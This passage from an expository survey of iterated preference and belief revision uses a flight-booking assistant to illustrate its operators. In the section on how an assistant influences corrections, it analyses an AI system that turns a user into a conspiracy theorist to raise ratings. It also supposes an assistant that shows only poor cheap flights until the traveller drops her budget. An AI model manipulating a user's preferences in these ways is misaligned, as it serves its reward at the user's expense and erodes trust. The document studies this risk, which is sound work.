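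In the example, the adjacent comparisons are x≻y and y≻z. If the assistant holds x≻y more firmly, it ends with z≻x≻y, and otherwise it ends with y≻z≻x. The assistant need not store a ranking of comparisons, but the theorem means that a rational agent acts as if it had one. Its response to z≻x reveals which comparison it values more. The idea comes from Amartya Sen, who proposed resolving conflicts among preferences using preferences over those preferences.

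The theorem does not determine how firmly an agent should hold each comparison. *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences*, the earlier version of this work, offers two simple schemes. One ranks all adjacent comparisons equally, so the assistant gives up both x≻y and y≻z and is left with only z≻x. The other, called "lexicographic" though unrelated to lexicographic revision, favours comparisons near the top of the prior and yields z≻x≻y.

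One can check the theorem by hand for three options, but with four, the postulates permit more than the theorem describes. Suppose the prior is a≻b≻c≻d. An agent could respond to c≻a by keeping a≻b, which gives c≻a≻b≻d, but respond to "c≻d and d≻a" by keeping b≻c, which gives b≻c≻d≻a. No single ranking of comparisons explains both responses, because the agent had to choose between a≻b and b≻c each time and chose differently. The last postulate does not apply, because c≻a≻b≻d is incompatible with d≻a.

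The 2021 version has a stronger postulate that excludes this agent. Whatever an agent concludes from two inputs together must follow from its conclusion after one of them, combined with the other. This agent concludes b≻c, which does not follow from c≻a≻b≻d combined with c≻d and d≻a. But the step-by-step procedure also violates the stronger postulate on some inputs. If the agent learns only d≻a, it can keep both a≻b and b≻c and give up c≻d. If it also learns c≻a, it can no longer keep both, so it keeps c≻d even if it holds c≻d least firmly. The 2021 version therefore restricts the postulate to "coordinated" inputs, where the second input does not interfere with the agent's choices in this way.

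Neither version can express the newest-first procedure, because both attach one fixed ranking of comparisons to each prior. The assistant could have reached x≻y≻z by hearing x≻y and then y≻z, or the other way around. If z≻x arrives next, newest-first gives y≻z≻x in the first case and z≻x≻y in the second. An agent that stores only x≻y≻z cannot tell the two cases apart, just as an agent with only a belief set could not tell which of two beliefs was stronger.

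### Removing as few comparisons as possible

An agent that doesn't rank its comparisons could try to remove as few of them as possible. *Efficient minimal preference change*, by Alechina, Liu and Logan, defines contraction this way. The agent's preference set contains every comparison that follows from the others, but may leave some options uncompared. A minimal contraction removes the fewest comparisons needed so that a given one no longer follows from the rest. To revise, the agent contracts and then expands, as in the AGM model.

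To give up p≻q, the agent must also remove either p≻r or r≻q for every option r between p and q, because otherwise p≻q follows again by transitivity. The minimum number of removals is therefore the number of options in between, plus one for p≻q itself. Alechina and colleagues' algorithm removes r≻q for every such r and takes time linear in the number of options. They also prove that five standard contraction postulates, plus one that fixes the number of removals, characterise minimal contraction exactly.

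The algorithm always removes comparisons on the same side, which matters because mixing sides can leave the old preference implied by the comparisons that remain. In their example, Alice ranks apples above pears, pears above oranges and oranges above bananas. She then learns about the health benefits of bananas and comes to prefer them to apples. She has to remove apple≻banana, along with either pear≻banana and orange≻banana, which moves bananas to the top, or apple≻pear and apple≻orange, which moves apples to the bottom. If she instead removed pear≻banana and apple≻orange, the chain apple≻pear≻orange≻banana would remain and still imply apple≻banana, so she would have to remove pear≻orange as well.

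That larger change is sometimes the sensible one. If Alice holds pear≻orange least firmly, Haret and Wallner's procedure gives it up and produces orange≻banana≻apple≻pear. Alechina and colleagues count this as four comparisons instead of three, but they give comparisons Alice inferred the same weight as those she stated. If she stated only the three comparisons between neighbouring fruits, the larger change withdraws only one of them.

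In the three-option example, the count does not determine which comparisons to remove. Starting from x≻y≻z, the assistant must remove x≻z and either x≻y or y≻z, so it removes two comparisons either way. The algorithm removes y≻z only because it was written to clear that side, and it arrives at z≻x≻y, whereas newest-first arrives at y≻z≻x.

An arbitrary choice is harmless in a single contraction, but in a sequence it can remove more comparisons than necessary. Suppose the traveller withdraws x≻z and then x≻y. The algorithm removes x≻z together with y≻z, then removes x≻y, and nothing is left. It could have kept y≻z by removing only the two comparisons she withdrew.

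To avoid such waste, the agent has to consider all the withdrawals together, and Alechina and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard. Their proof uses the problem of cutting the fewest connections in a network so that no path joins any of several given pairs of points. Each point represents an option, and each connection represents a tie between two options. Since ties are transitive, a path between two points lets the agent infer that those options tie, so withdrawing that tie means cutting every path between them. The network problem is NP-hard even when every point is connected to every other, so contraction by a set is NP-hard even when all the preferences are ties.

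An efficient algorithm exists for "uncoupled" sets, in which the preferences to remove fall into groups that share no options. This covers some practical cases, such as contracting by another agent's preferences when that agent ranks its options in a single sequence.

### Newest first or as many as possible?

The newest-first procedure is fast because it does not minimise anything. Checking consistency could be a hard satisfiability problem with formulas, but with comparisons it only requires looking for a cycle, which takes linear time. The procedure makes m checks for m comparisons, so its total time grows roughly with m².

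Since the procedure only adds arrows to an acyclic graph, methods for growing graphs might speed it up. *An Improved Algorithm for Incremental Cycle Detection and Topological Ordering* (2018) reduces the expected total time to roughly m^(4/3), and *Almost-Linear Time Algorithms for Incremental Graphs* (2023) finds the first cycle in almost linear total time. These bounds do not carry over automatically, because newest-first has to skip any comparison that would create a cycle and continue.

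The agent might prefer to keep as many corrections as possible. In the traveller's cycle, this doesn't determine which corrections to keep, because all three maximal subsets contain two. (A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the same cycle gives all three flights equal scores.) In larger sets, keeping the most corrections and keeping the newest can lead to very different results. Suppose there are ten other flights, and the traveller has said that x beats each of them and that each of them beats z. Her newest correction is z≻x. Newest-first keeps it and drops one of the two older comparisons for each of the ten flights, so it retains 11 of the 21 corrections, whereas dropping only z≻x would retain 20.

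Finding the largest acyclic subset of the comparisons is NP-hard in general, but keeping half of them is easy. Every comparison agrees with either a given ranking of the options or its reverse, so at least one of the two satisfies half or more. Doing much better appears to be difficult. *Hardness of Approximation for Morse Matching* (2018) reports that if the Unique Games Conjecture, an unproven assumption in complexity theory, is true, then no efficient method can always find an acyclic subset with more than ½+δ of the comparisons, even in graphs where removing a small fraction δ of them would leave no cycles.

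Memory is also an obstacle for an agent that sees each comparison once and does not keep a full record. *Noisy Boolean Hidden Matching with Applications* (2021) proves that even a close one-pass estimate of the size of the largest acyclic subset requires memory that grows at least as fast as the square root of the problem size.

### Storing a ranking or a ranking of rankings

After the cycle, a newest-first assistant ranks the flights y≻z≻x. Suppose it now stores only this ranking, and the traveller looks again at x and z and decides that x is better after all. The new correction, x≻z, forms a cycle only with z≻x. Haret and Wallner's postulates therefore require the assistant to keep y≻z and y≻x, and the result is

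y≻x≻z

Minimal contraction and the Kendall tau distance lead to the same ranking, which puts y above x. But the traveller never said that y was better than x. The assistant inferred it from y≻z and z≻x, and she has just taken back z≻x. She did say x≻y, which is consistent with everything she still maintains, but the ranking could not store a correction that had been overridden.

The assistant can recover it by ranking the six possible rankings of the flights. Each of these rankings is now treated as an option, and a comparison such as x≻y is a formula that three of them satisfy. If all six start tied, lexicographic revision ranks them as follows, where 1 is best and equal numbers are ties.

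| Ranking | After x≻y | After y≻z | After z≻x | After x≻z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x≻y≻z | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| x≻z≻y | 1 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| y≻x≻z | 2 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| y≻z≻x | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| z≻x≻y | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| z≻y≻x | 2 | 4 | 3 | 6 |

The third correction puts y≻z≻x first, as before, and moves x≻y≻z to fourth place. But x≻y≻z is still first among the rankings that violate z≻x, because it satisfies both of the earlier corrections. When x≻z arrives, x≻y≻z returns to the top, which restores the traveller's first correction.

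Natural and restrained revision of the six rankings also produce this recovery. After the cycle, both select z≻x≻y, because they give up y≻z instead of x≻y, but after x≻z they too return to x≻y≻z. The recovery may sometimes be unwelcome. If the assistant had shown the traveller the full ranking y≻z≻x and she had approved it, she would have endorsed y≻x, and the assistant should have recorded that as a separate correction.

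A result in *On Definite Iterated Belief Revision with Belief Algebras* (Meng, Long and colleagues, 2025) also supports lexicographic revision in particular. When an agent revises one ordering by another, the result must be an ordering, it must keep every strict preference in the new ordering, and the old ordering must break any ties in the new one. Exactly one operator meets these conditions. If the new ordering merely places the three rankings that satisfy a comparison above the three that do not, that operator is lexicographic revision. Meng and colleagues want a unique answer for cases such as urban traffic management, where several agents with the same beliefs must respond identically to the same news.

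Meng and colleagues' three conditions do not apply directly to a comparison of only two flights. Any ordering of x, y and z that puts x above z must also rank y relative to them, and y cannot tie with both. To handle this incomplete information, they compare sets of possibilities instead of single ones, and with further postulates they again obtain a unique result.

A ranking of rankings soon becomes too large to write down, since ten flights have 3,628,800 rankings. The assistant can instead store the list of comparisons and run the newest-first procedure on it, which always finds the top-ranked ranking or rankings. As with formulas, a correction becomes redundant once the traveller repeats or reverses it, so the assistant needs only the latest comparison for each pair of flights, stored in order of arrival. Ten flights require at most 45 comparisons. Here, the assistant can delete z≻x once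 the traveller reports x≻z, but it must keep x≻y, even though that correction had no effect on its proposal after the cycle.

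## Should the latest correction always win?

The newest-first procedure always keeps the traveller's last correction. So do lexicographic, natural and restrained revision, which all satisfy the success postulate. One reason to build an assistant this way is that the trip is hers, so if she says she is willing to go over budget, the assistant has no authority to overrule her. Another is that she may have changed her mind, in which case her earlier requests are out of date.

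But people also press the wrong button, pass on requests from colleagues who know little about the trip, and ask for things they soon regret. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, a user with health problems who tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard that and help her order fast food. Under success, the assistant places the order. But Alice made her first request for exactly this situation, and she cannot bind herself in advance if the assistant always obeys her latest message.

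Konieczny and Pino Pérez (2008), in *Improvement Operators*, consider the usual revision operators too strong for some inputs, because an agent can trust a source somewhat without trusting it enough to accept whatever it reports. Whether the latest correction should win depends largely on why it conflicts with the earlier ones.

### Four causes of the same message

Suppose the assistant has revised lexicographically by b (within budget) and then by d (direct), so its ordering is bd > b̄d > bd̄ > b̄d̄. The traveller now writes "Forget the budget", and the assistant records ¬b. She could have written this for at least four reasons.

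| Cause | What happened | Sensible response | Ordering afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier error | The budget came from another passenger's profile | Delete b | {bd, b̄d} > {bd̄, b̄d̄} |
| New error | She meant to write to someone else | Ignore ¬b | bd > b̄d > bd̄ > b̄d̄ |
| New information, same tastes | The budget airline is on strike | Choose among flights that satisfy ¬b, for now | bd > b̄d > bd̄ > b̄d̄ |
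| Change of taste | She has come to dislike budget airlines | Revise by ¬b | b̄d > b̄d̄ > bd > bd̄ |

Only the change of taste calls for ordinary revision. The last row uses lexicographic revision because her dislike covers cheap flights in general.

If the assistant revises by ¬b when the budget was never hers, it ranks an expensive flight with a stop above a cheap direct one, although she doesn't want to spend more. Revision does no harm during the strike, because the best flight is b̄d whether or not the assistant changes its ordering. But after the strike ends, the assistant wrongly keeps avoiding cheap flights.

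Lang and van der Torre argue that much of what looks like a change of preference comes from new information. Information from the world or other people mainly affects an agent's beliefs, and its preferences often change only as a result. Besides the sushi case, they describe someone who wants to go for a walk until it starts to rain. This person still likes walking in sunshine best and walking in rain least, so only the weather and the person's beliefs about it have changed. They contrast this with a change in the person, such as growing tired of one brand of mustard and starting to like another better.

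As with the sushi, the boundary depends partly on the description. In another of their examples, Alice is looking for a flat and cares more about price than quality. Then she wins ten million dollars in a lottery and cares most about quality. If the description includes her wealth, her tastes need not have changed. An assistant that records her wealth could go back to prioritizing price if she lost the money, whereas one that had only revised her preferences would keep showing her expensive flats.

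### Revision and update

The walker in the rain and the sushi eater need different operations. Revision handles new information about a world that has stayed the same, while update handles information that the world has changed.

Suppose the assistant knows that either the morning flight or the evening flight has a free seat, but not both. It then learns that the morning flight has one. Under revision, this is news about the situation as it already stood, so the evening flight must be full. Under update, it is news of a change, such as the airline adding seats to the morning flight, so the assistant has learned nothing about the evening flight, which may still have a free seat.

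Update also justifies giving newer reports priority, because in a changing world an older report may have been true when it was made but be false now. Delgrande and colleagues rejected this priority for a static world.

The choice of revision operator matters even when only beliefs should change. Lang and van der Torre ask whether hearing something an agent already believed can change its preferences. Under lexicographic revision it can, as a flight version of their example shows. The assistant expects the traveller to take a direct flight and expects it to be on time. If she took a flight with a stop, it would expect a delay. She most prefers a punctual flight with a stop, because it is cheaper, then a punctual direct flight, then a late flight with a stop, and last a late direct flight. The assistant compares the outcome it expects from each choice, a punctual direct flight or a late one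 with a stop, and recommends flying direct.

The assistant then hears that her flight will be on time. Lexicographic revision makes every on-time case, including the one with a stop, more plausible than every late case. The assistant therefore switches its recommendation to the flight with a stop, even though it already expected her to be on time. Natural revision leaves its beliefs and recommendation unchanged. The switch makes sense if the news was that all flights are running on time today, but not if it concerned only the direct flight.

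### Letting repetition decide

People usually make a mistaken correction only once, but they will repeat one they mean. Konieczny and Pino Pérez's improvement operators build on this idea by replacing the success condition with a weaker one, that the agent accepts a correction once it has received it often enough. Each time the agent receives the correction, the options that satisfy it move up slightly relative to the others.

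The classes of the ordering are numbered from the top, starting at 0. Each correction adds 1 to the number of every option that violates it, and the classes are then renumbered to close any gaps. The traveller's corrections produce the following run, in which she has to repeat her complaint about the cheap direct flight.

| Correction | Ordering afterwards | Do all the best flights satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
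| b | {bd, bd̄} > {b̄d, b̄d̄} | yes |
| d | bd > {bd̄, b̄d} > b̄d̄ | yes |
| ¬(b∧d) | {bd, bd̄, b̄d} > b̄d̄ | no |
| ¬(b∧d) again | {bd̄, b̄d} > {bd, b̄d̄} | yes |
| ¬(b∧d) a third time | {bd̄, b̄d} > b̄d̄ > bd | yes |

After d, the cheap flight with a stop and the expensive direct flight are tied, because each violates one request. They would also be tied if she had asked for d before b. Her first complaint then only brings bd level with these two flights, so the assistant might offer her the 4 a.m. departure again. An improvement operator never goes straight from accepting a formula to accepting its negation, but must first pass through a stage of accepting neither.

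The second complaint changes the proposal, and the third moves bd to the bottom. The ordering is then the same as if a single lexicographic revision by ¬(b∧d) had been applied to bd > {bd̄, b̄d} > b̄d̄, and further repetition changes nothing. In general, the number of repetitions needed to reach the lexicographic result is at most the position of the lowest class that contains an option satisfying the correction. Here that is the third class.

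Konieczny and Pino Pérez prove that if the agent's state is just an ordering, there is only one improvement operator. It resembles the scheme of Booth and colleagues in which every option has a good-day position and a bad-day position one place below it. Because the ordering determines these positions, the agent can repeat the operation without extra information.

As long as no gaps open, an agent that starts from a flat ordering simply counts how many corrections each option has violated. Closing the gaps throws part of the count away. Suppose the traveller starts afresh and asks for a direct flight ten times. The ordering after the tenth request is the same as after the first:

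{bd, b̄d} > {bd̄, b̄d̄}

One accidental ¬d now makes all four flights equal, and a second makes the assistant prefer flights with a stop. Her ten requests protected against this no better than one would have. How well an improvement operator withstands accidental corrections therefore depends on how many classes separate the options, and a coarse ordering gives little protection.

Closing the gaps also has the advantage that a limited number of contrary requests can undo a request, no matter how often someone has repeated it. Konieczny and Pino Pérez show that a suitable sequence of improvements leads from any ordering to any other. By contrast, with most of the familiar revision operators, a long enough history can leave the agent with a single best option, and no later correction can make the agent undecided again.

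Improvement suits an assistant that expects slips and can tolerate acting on one. It works poorly for a traveller whose tastes have really changed, because she will have to say so several times. Refinement is an even more cautious way to handle a mild suggestion, because it only breaks ties, no matter how often she repeats herself.

### Asking for an explanation first

An assistant can also judge a correction by its content. In credibility-limited revision, which Sven Ove Hansson and colleagues introduced in 2001, the agent revises as usual if the input belongs to a set of credible inputs and otherwise keeps its beliefs. One condition they considered is that anything that follows from a credible statement is also credible.

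In *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision*, Booth and Varzinczak (2026) find this condition too strong. Few people would believe someone who said, "My five-year-old nephew had lunch with King Charles today." They might well believe it if the speaker added that the King had visited a local school. The longer statement implies the shorter one, yet only the longer one is credible at first hearing.

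To model this, Booth and Varzinczak give every option a lower and an upper rank, where smaller numbers are again better. The best options in any set are those whose lower rank is no greater than the smallest upper rank in the set. If every option's lower rank is at most its upper rank, this produces an interval order, which can represent blurred comparisons. For example, if three fares have the ranks 0–1, 1–2 and 2–3, the first ties with the second and the second ties with the third, but the first is strictly better than the third. A total preorder cannot represent this because it makes ties transitive.

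They then allow an option's upper rank to be smaller than its lower rank, which marks the option as unstable. Suppose the traveller has kept to her budget for years, and each option also specifies who pays.

| Option | Lower rank | Upper rank |
|---|---|---|
| Within budget, whoever pays | 0 | 0 |
| Over budget, she pays | 2 | 1 |
| Over budget, her employer pays | 2 | 2 |

If she says only that she wants to go over budget, neither of the two over-budget options qualifies as best, because both have a lower rank of 2 and the smallest upper rank among them is 1. The assistant has nothing to propose and sets the correction aside. If she says, "over budget, and my employer is paying", only the last option remains. Its lower rank equals its upper rank, so the assistant accepts the correction.

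This behaviour makes most sense if setting a correction aside means asking about it. Booth and Varzinczak describe such an input as possibly "on hold" until an explanation arrives. Answering a question takes the traveller a moment, and her answer can show whether the correction was a slip or new information about who is paying.

Refusing a correction is harder to defend when the correction is an instruction than when it is a report. A traveller who has come to dislike budget airlines doesn't have to explain why to her assistant, and she may have no reason beyond the dislike itself. The rule also works worst when she most needs it, because the more wrong the assistant is about her, the more of her true corrections it will reject as not credible.

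Like Katsuno and Mendelzon's theorem, the theory covers only one revision step, so it does not determine how an accepted correction should change the two ranks. Booth and Varzinczak expect the iterated case to show the purpose of some of the extra structure in their orderings.

### Learning which source to trust

When corrections come from several sources, an assistant could give priority to the more reliable one. *Belief revision by examples* considers how to learn which source that is. In its example, an unmanned vehicle has two long-range sensors, and one identifies a distant object as a wall while the other identifies it as a fence. As the vehicle approaches, its vision system establishes that the object is a fence. When the two sensors disagree again later, the vehicle has a reason to believe the one that was right before.

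The paper turns this idea into a search for weights. To score an option, the agent counts the attributes on which the option differs from what each source said, multiplies each count by that source's weight, and adds the results. It then chooses the option with the smallest total. When the agent knows the correct outcome, it looks for weights that would have produced it. With two sources, only the ratio of the weights matters.

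Suppose a couple are travelling together. She asks for a cheap direct flight, and he asks for an expensive one with a stop. Let v be the weight given to her request and w the weight given to his.

| Flight | Differs from her request | Differs from his request | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| bd | 0 | 2 | 2w |
| bd̄ | 1 | 1 | v + w |
| b̄d | 1 | 1 | v + w |
| b̄d̄ | 2 | 0 | 2v |

If they both say after the trip that bd would have been best, v must be greater than w, and the assistant should give her more weight next time. But they may instead agree that the cheap flight with a stop was best. No weights can single out that flight, because b̄d always has the same total as it does.

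When no weighting explains an outcome, *Belief revision by examples* suggests that a source may be reliable on some subjects and unreliable on others. The couple's verdict fits this well because she was right about the budget and he was right about the stop. The assistant should learn to trust each of them on a different attribute.

The vehicle could learn because its vision system provided the correct answer. For preferences, the nearest equivalent is what people say after the trip. By then they know what the flight was like, but they haven't experienced the alternatives, and their verdict is itself feedback that could be mistaken.

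### Corrections that arrive together

If two people send requests at the same moment, neither is the latest. If the assistant joins their requests b and d into the single formula b∧d and ¬b arrives next, it also drops the request for a direct flight, as described earlier.

*Parallel Belief Revision via Order Aggregation* offers a way to avoid this loss. The agent revises its ordering by each correction separately, merges the resulting orderings, and then revises the merged ordering by the conjunction of all the corrections. The simplest merge puts the best options from every ordering together in the top class, removes them from all the orderings, and repeats the procedure for the next class until no options are left.

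Suppose the assistant starts with all four flights tied. Revising by b and by d separately gives

{bd, bd̄} > {b̄d, b̄d̄}

{bd, b̄d} > {bd̄, b̄d̄}

Three flights are at the top of at least one ordering, so the merge is

{bd, bd̄, b̄d} > b̄d̄

This fails success, since the best flights include some that satisfy only one request. Revising by b∧d repairs it:

bd > {bd̄, b̄d} > b̄d̄

If the couple then give up on the budget, the assistant offers the expensive direct flight. DP2 ruled out this ordering for a single revision by b∧d. Treating the requests as a set avoids the conflict, because DP2 applies when a new correction contradicts everything in the old one, and ¬b contradicts b but not d.

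The method also guarantees that a flight never gains on another flight that satisfies all the same corrections in the set. It does not guarantee that an unchallenged request will survive. Delgrande and Jin proposed a postulate that would require this, but *Parallel Belief Revision via Order Aggregation* gives a counterexample. In it, someone learns that an adder and a multiplier in a circuit both work, then learns that the multiplier doesn't. She should normally keep believing that the adder works, but not if she is convinced that a friend has wired them so that either both work or neither does.

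The operator used for the separate revisions affects whether the method respects such a connection. Suppose the couple initially want both attributes or neither, so the assistant starts from {bd, b̄d̄} > {bd̄, b̄d}. They ask for b and d together, then for ¬b. The assistant offers b̄d̄ under natural or restrained revision, which keeps the connection, but lexicographic revision leads it to offer b̄d, which keeps the request for a direct flight.

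If the two people contradict each other outright, the final step is impossible, because no flight satisfies both b and ¬b. The merge still works. Suppose they have already agreed on a direct flight when she asks for b and he asks for ¬b. Merging the two revised orderings returns

{bd, b̄d} > {bd̄, b̄d̄}

Their requests about the budget cancel out, and the wish they share remains.

### When the assistant influences the corrections

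All these models take the stream of corrections as given, but a booking assistant influences it, because people correct what they see. After the complaint about the 4 a.m. flight, an assistant that uses lexicographic revision proposes an expensive direct flight, and the user's next correction will probably be about the price. One that uses natural revision proposes a cheap flight with a stop, and the next correction will probably be about the stop. Comparing the two operators on one fixed stream leaves out this difference.

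An assistant that plans ahead could also exploit its influence. Carroll and colleagues model this by extending the standard decision model of reinforcement learning, in which an agent's actions change the state of the world and earn rewards. In their version, actions can also change the person's reward function, and therefore how the person judges the same action. They say that an agent influences a person if the person's reward function develops differently than it would have if the agent had done nothing.

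In one of their examples, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. At first he would rate this at −100. Once exposed, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and rates each further exposure at +100. If the system judges every step by Bob's preferences at that moment, it scores higher by converting him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks have an objective close to this one, as does an assistant that obeys the success postulate and tries to satisfy as many corrections as it can.

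Judging everything by Bob's initial preferences protects him only if they were sound. If he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the system has an incentive to keep him one, and to change him back if he later changes his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Planning only one step ahead doesn't remove the problem either. A system that does so will choose clickbait, because the reward is immediate and the loss of trust comes later.

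They compare eight objectives, including the person's final preferences and the preferences the person would have had without the system. Each can either lead to undesirable influence or make the system too cautious to be useful. One of the strictest allows a course of action only if it scores at least as well as doing nothing under every reward function the person could have. In Bob's case, only doing nothing meets this condition.

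A booking assistant could behave the same way without breaking any postulate. Suppose its developers reward it when the traveller accepts a proposal, and she accepts expensive flights more readily. It could show her only the worst of the cheap flights until she writes "Forget the budget". By then she may mean it, and under the success postulate the assistant should comply.

No revision operator can detect this, because its inputs are the old ordering and the correction, and neither records what the assistant did to prompt the correction. Recording the assistant's actions would not settle every case. Carroll and colleagues point out that the influence can look desirable when the same numbers come with a different story. For example, the traveller might send the same message after an honest warning that every cheap flight that week leaves at 4 a.m.

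## Does the ordering settle, and on the right answer?

The postulates constrain how an operator handles one or two corrections at a time. They don't settle which orderings a long sequence of corrections can produce, or whether the ordering will eventually stop changing. Liberatore studies which orderings an operator can turn into which others through some sequence of corrections, and calls these its abilities.

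### What a sequence of corrections can reach

| Ability | What some sequence of corrections can do | Lexicographic, natural, restrained | Very radical | Full meet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learnable | Turn the flat ordering into any other | yes | yes | no |
| Correcting | Reverse the order of any two options | yes | yes | yes |
| Damascan | Turn any ordering upside down | yes | yes | no |
| Equating | Make any two options tie | no | yes | yes |
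| Plastic | Turn any ordering into any other except the flat one | no | yes | no |
| Amnesic | Turn any ordering into the flat one | no | no | no |

Lexicographic, natural and restrained revision can build any ordering from a flat start, working from the bottom class upwards. Suppose the target is bd̄ > {bd, b̄d} > b̄d̄. The traveller asks for the expensive flight with a stop, then for a direct flight, then for the cheap flight with a stop:

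b̄d̄ > {bd, bd̄, b̄d}

{bd, b̄d} > b̄d̄ > bd̄

bd̄ > {bd, b̄d} > b̄d̄

For each correction, the flights that satisfy it all start in a single class, so all three operators lift those flights to the top. She reverses an ordering by asking for its classes one at a time, from best to worst.

Once these operators have separated two flights, they cannot make them tie again. Every class after a revision lies inside a class from before it, so two flights can tie afterwards only if they tied already. While all four flights are tied, the traveller can still steer the assistant to any of the 75 orderings. Once she has asked for b, she can reach only 38. After she also asks for d, she can reach 24 under lexicographic or restrained revision and 30 under natural revision, which has left one tie unbroken.

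Full meet revision has the opposite weakness. From a flat start it never produces more than two classes, so it can reach only 14 of the other 74 orderings. Liberatore points out that operators can compensate for each other's limitations, and that an agent with both lexicographic and full meet revision is plastic. He also warns that an ability is only worth having where the application needs it.

### Withdrawing a preference

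Suppose the traveller has asked for b and then d, and now writes, "Actually, I don't mind whether it's direct." She wants to go back to the ordering {bd, bd̄} > {b̄d, b̄d̄}. Under lexicographic, natural or restrained revision, no formula restores it. If the assistant records ¬d, it starts to prefer flights with a stop, and if it records "direct or not direct", nothing changes.

Very radical revision can get there, but only by a detour. Its ordering after b and d is bd > b̄d > {bd̄, b̄d̄}. If she gives up her budget and then asks for it again, the assistant moves to

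b̄d > b̄d̄ > {bd, bd̄}

{bd, bd̄} > {b̄d, b̄d̄}

The second ordering is the one she wanted, but she had to say something she didn't mean to reach it, and in the meantime the assistant would have offered her an expensive flight.

She can't withdraw everything, even through a series of further corrections, if the operator satisfies success and leaves the ordering unchanged when the input is a tautology. Liberatore proves that such an operator can never return to the flat ordering. Suppose revising some ordering by c produces the flat one. Every option is then among the best, so by success every option satisfies c, which makes c a tautology. But revising by a tautology changes nothing, so the ordering was already flat.

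The proof also shows which conditions could be dropped. Konieczny and Pino Pérez's improvement operators violate success, and with them a single ¬d cancels a single d. Liberatore considers keeping natural revision but letting a tautology reset the ordering to flat, reasoning that accepting everything makes all possibilities equal, though he finds this exception somewhat artificial. It also resets too much, since a traveller who has changed her mind about one attribute must restate all her other wishes.

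A better solution is to treat a withdrawal as a contraction rather than a revision. A contraction only removes a formula. An assistant that stores the list of corrections can delete d, provided it has not thrown away an older correction that d made redundant.

Another solution is the evidence reading, on which corrections are clues to a settled ordering. The assistant then ranks all 75 orderings as hypotheses, and "she doesn't mind whether it's direct" is an ordinary formula, true of three of them. To accept it, the assistant moves some hypotheses up and doesn't need to make any of them tied. If the assistant also keeps her request to stay within budget, in the strong sense that every flight within budget ranks above every flight over budget, only the hypothesis {bd, bd̄} > {b̄d, b̄d̄} is left.

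### Finding a fixed target

On the evidence reading, there is also a right answer, so one can ask whether the assistant finds it. Formal learning theory judges revision rules by whether they find the truth. Lin contrasts this with the AGM tradition, which judges them by intuitions about rationality. Kelly (1998) analysed several well-known revision methods for their ability to find the truth and concluded that this ability depends sharply on the methods' details.

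Baltag, Gierasimczuk and Smets (2019), in *Truth-Tracking by Belief Revision*, give the standard framework. It consists of a set of possibilities, one of which is actual, and a set of reports the agent might receive. Each report is true of some possibilities and false of others, and no two possibilities make exactly the same reports true. The agent receives an endless stream of reports, which is sound if every report in it is true and complete if every true report eventually appears. A method identifies a possibility in the limit if, on every sound and complete stream for that possibility, the method names it alone from some finite stage onward. The agent need not know when it has reached this stage.

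A method is universal if, from a suitable initial ordering, it can identify everything that any method can. Baltag and colleagues prove that lexicographic revision and conditioning, which permanently deletes every possibility that contradicts a report, are universal on sound and complete streams. Natural revision, which they call minimal revision, is not universal on these streams.

Their counterexample has only three possibilities, and it fits the traveller's flights x, y and z. Suppose the assistant knows that her ranking is one of these:

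- A: x is best, and y and z tie.
- B: x and y tie for best, and z is worst.
- C: x is best, then y, then z.

She reports only strict preferences. The report x≻y is true of A and C, and y≻z is true of B and C. Her actual ranking is C, and she alternates between the two reports.

| Report | Natural revision | Lexicographic revision |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | A > B > C | A > B > C |
| x≻y | A > B > C | A > C > B |
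| y≻z | B > A > C | C > B > A |
| x≻y | A > B > C | C > A > B |
| y≻z | B > A > C | C > B > A |

Lexicographic revision settles on C at the second report. Natural revision switches between A and B forever, although everything she says is true. No initial ordering would let natural revision identify all three. Every report that is true of A is also true of C, so the assistant can recognise A only if A starts strictly above C. The same goes for B. But if both start above C, something ranked above C always fits the latest report, so C never moves.

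Lexicographic revision also needs the right initial ordering. If C started above A, a traveller whose true ranking was A would never say anything to change that order. The assistant has to presume that she is indifferent between two flights until she reports a preference.

The general proof extends this idea. If any method can identify the possibilities, each possibility s has a finite "tell-tale". This is a set of reports true of s such that any rival that also fits them would eventually produce a report that is false of s. For A, the tell-tale is x≻y, since C also fits it but would eventually produce y≻z. Baltag and colleagues choose the tell-tales so that they can rank every possibility above all the rivals that fit its tell-tale. Once all the reports in the true possibility's tell-tale have arrived, conditioning has deleted every possibility ranked above the true one. If all reports are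 true, lexicographic revision selects the same best possibility.

With infinitely many possibilities, this ranking may have no top. Suppose the traveller's spending limit could be any whole number of euros, and she only ever says that it is "at most" some amount. If her limit is 300, an assistant that starts by guessing 200 will never hear anything that contradicts its guess. It would have to start by guessing the highest possible limit, and there is none. Baltag and colleagues prove that, for this reason, if the initial ordering must have a best element in every set, no method that keeps its conjecture whenever a new report fits it can be universal. The problem cannot arise with a finite list of flights.

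### Why natural revision forgets

In the table, natural revision accepts x≻y and then loses it when y≻z arrives, even though the two reports are compatible. Kelly (1999), in *Iterated Belief Revision, Reliability, and Inductive Amnesia*, found that strict forms of minimal change can predict the future only if they cannot remember the past, a limitation he called inductive amnesia.

The three rankings show the trade-off. An assistant that starts with both A and B above C predicts, after x≻y, that the traveller will never prefer y to z. When she does, it forgets x≻y. If it starts with all three rankings tied, it remembers both reports and arrives at C. But then it can never identify A, because if A is correct, A and C stay tied after x≻y.

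Baccini, Christoff and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Afraid of Minimal Revision?*, prove that natural revision settles on the right answer if each possibility has some finite set of reports that is true of it alone and the agent starts from a flat ordering. The true possibility then starts among the best, and no true report can remove it. Each rival drops out at the first report that is false of it. Natural revision works as a filter here because there are no earlier preferences for it to preserve.

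One case in which this always works is a finite set of possibilities where, for every report, the agent could also receive its denial. If the traveller could say "I don't prefer y to z", the assistant could tell A from C. For a system that learns from comparisons, a "no preference" button is therefore more than a convenience. (Baltag and colleagues' counterexample for streams with denials has just four possibilities, but its list of reports leaves out the denials, so it does not conflict with this result.)

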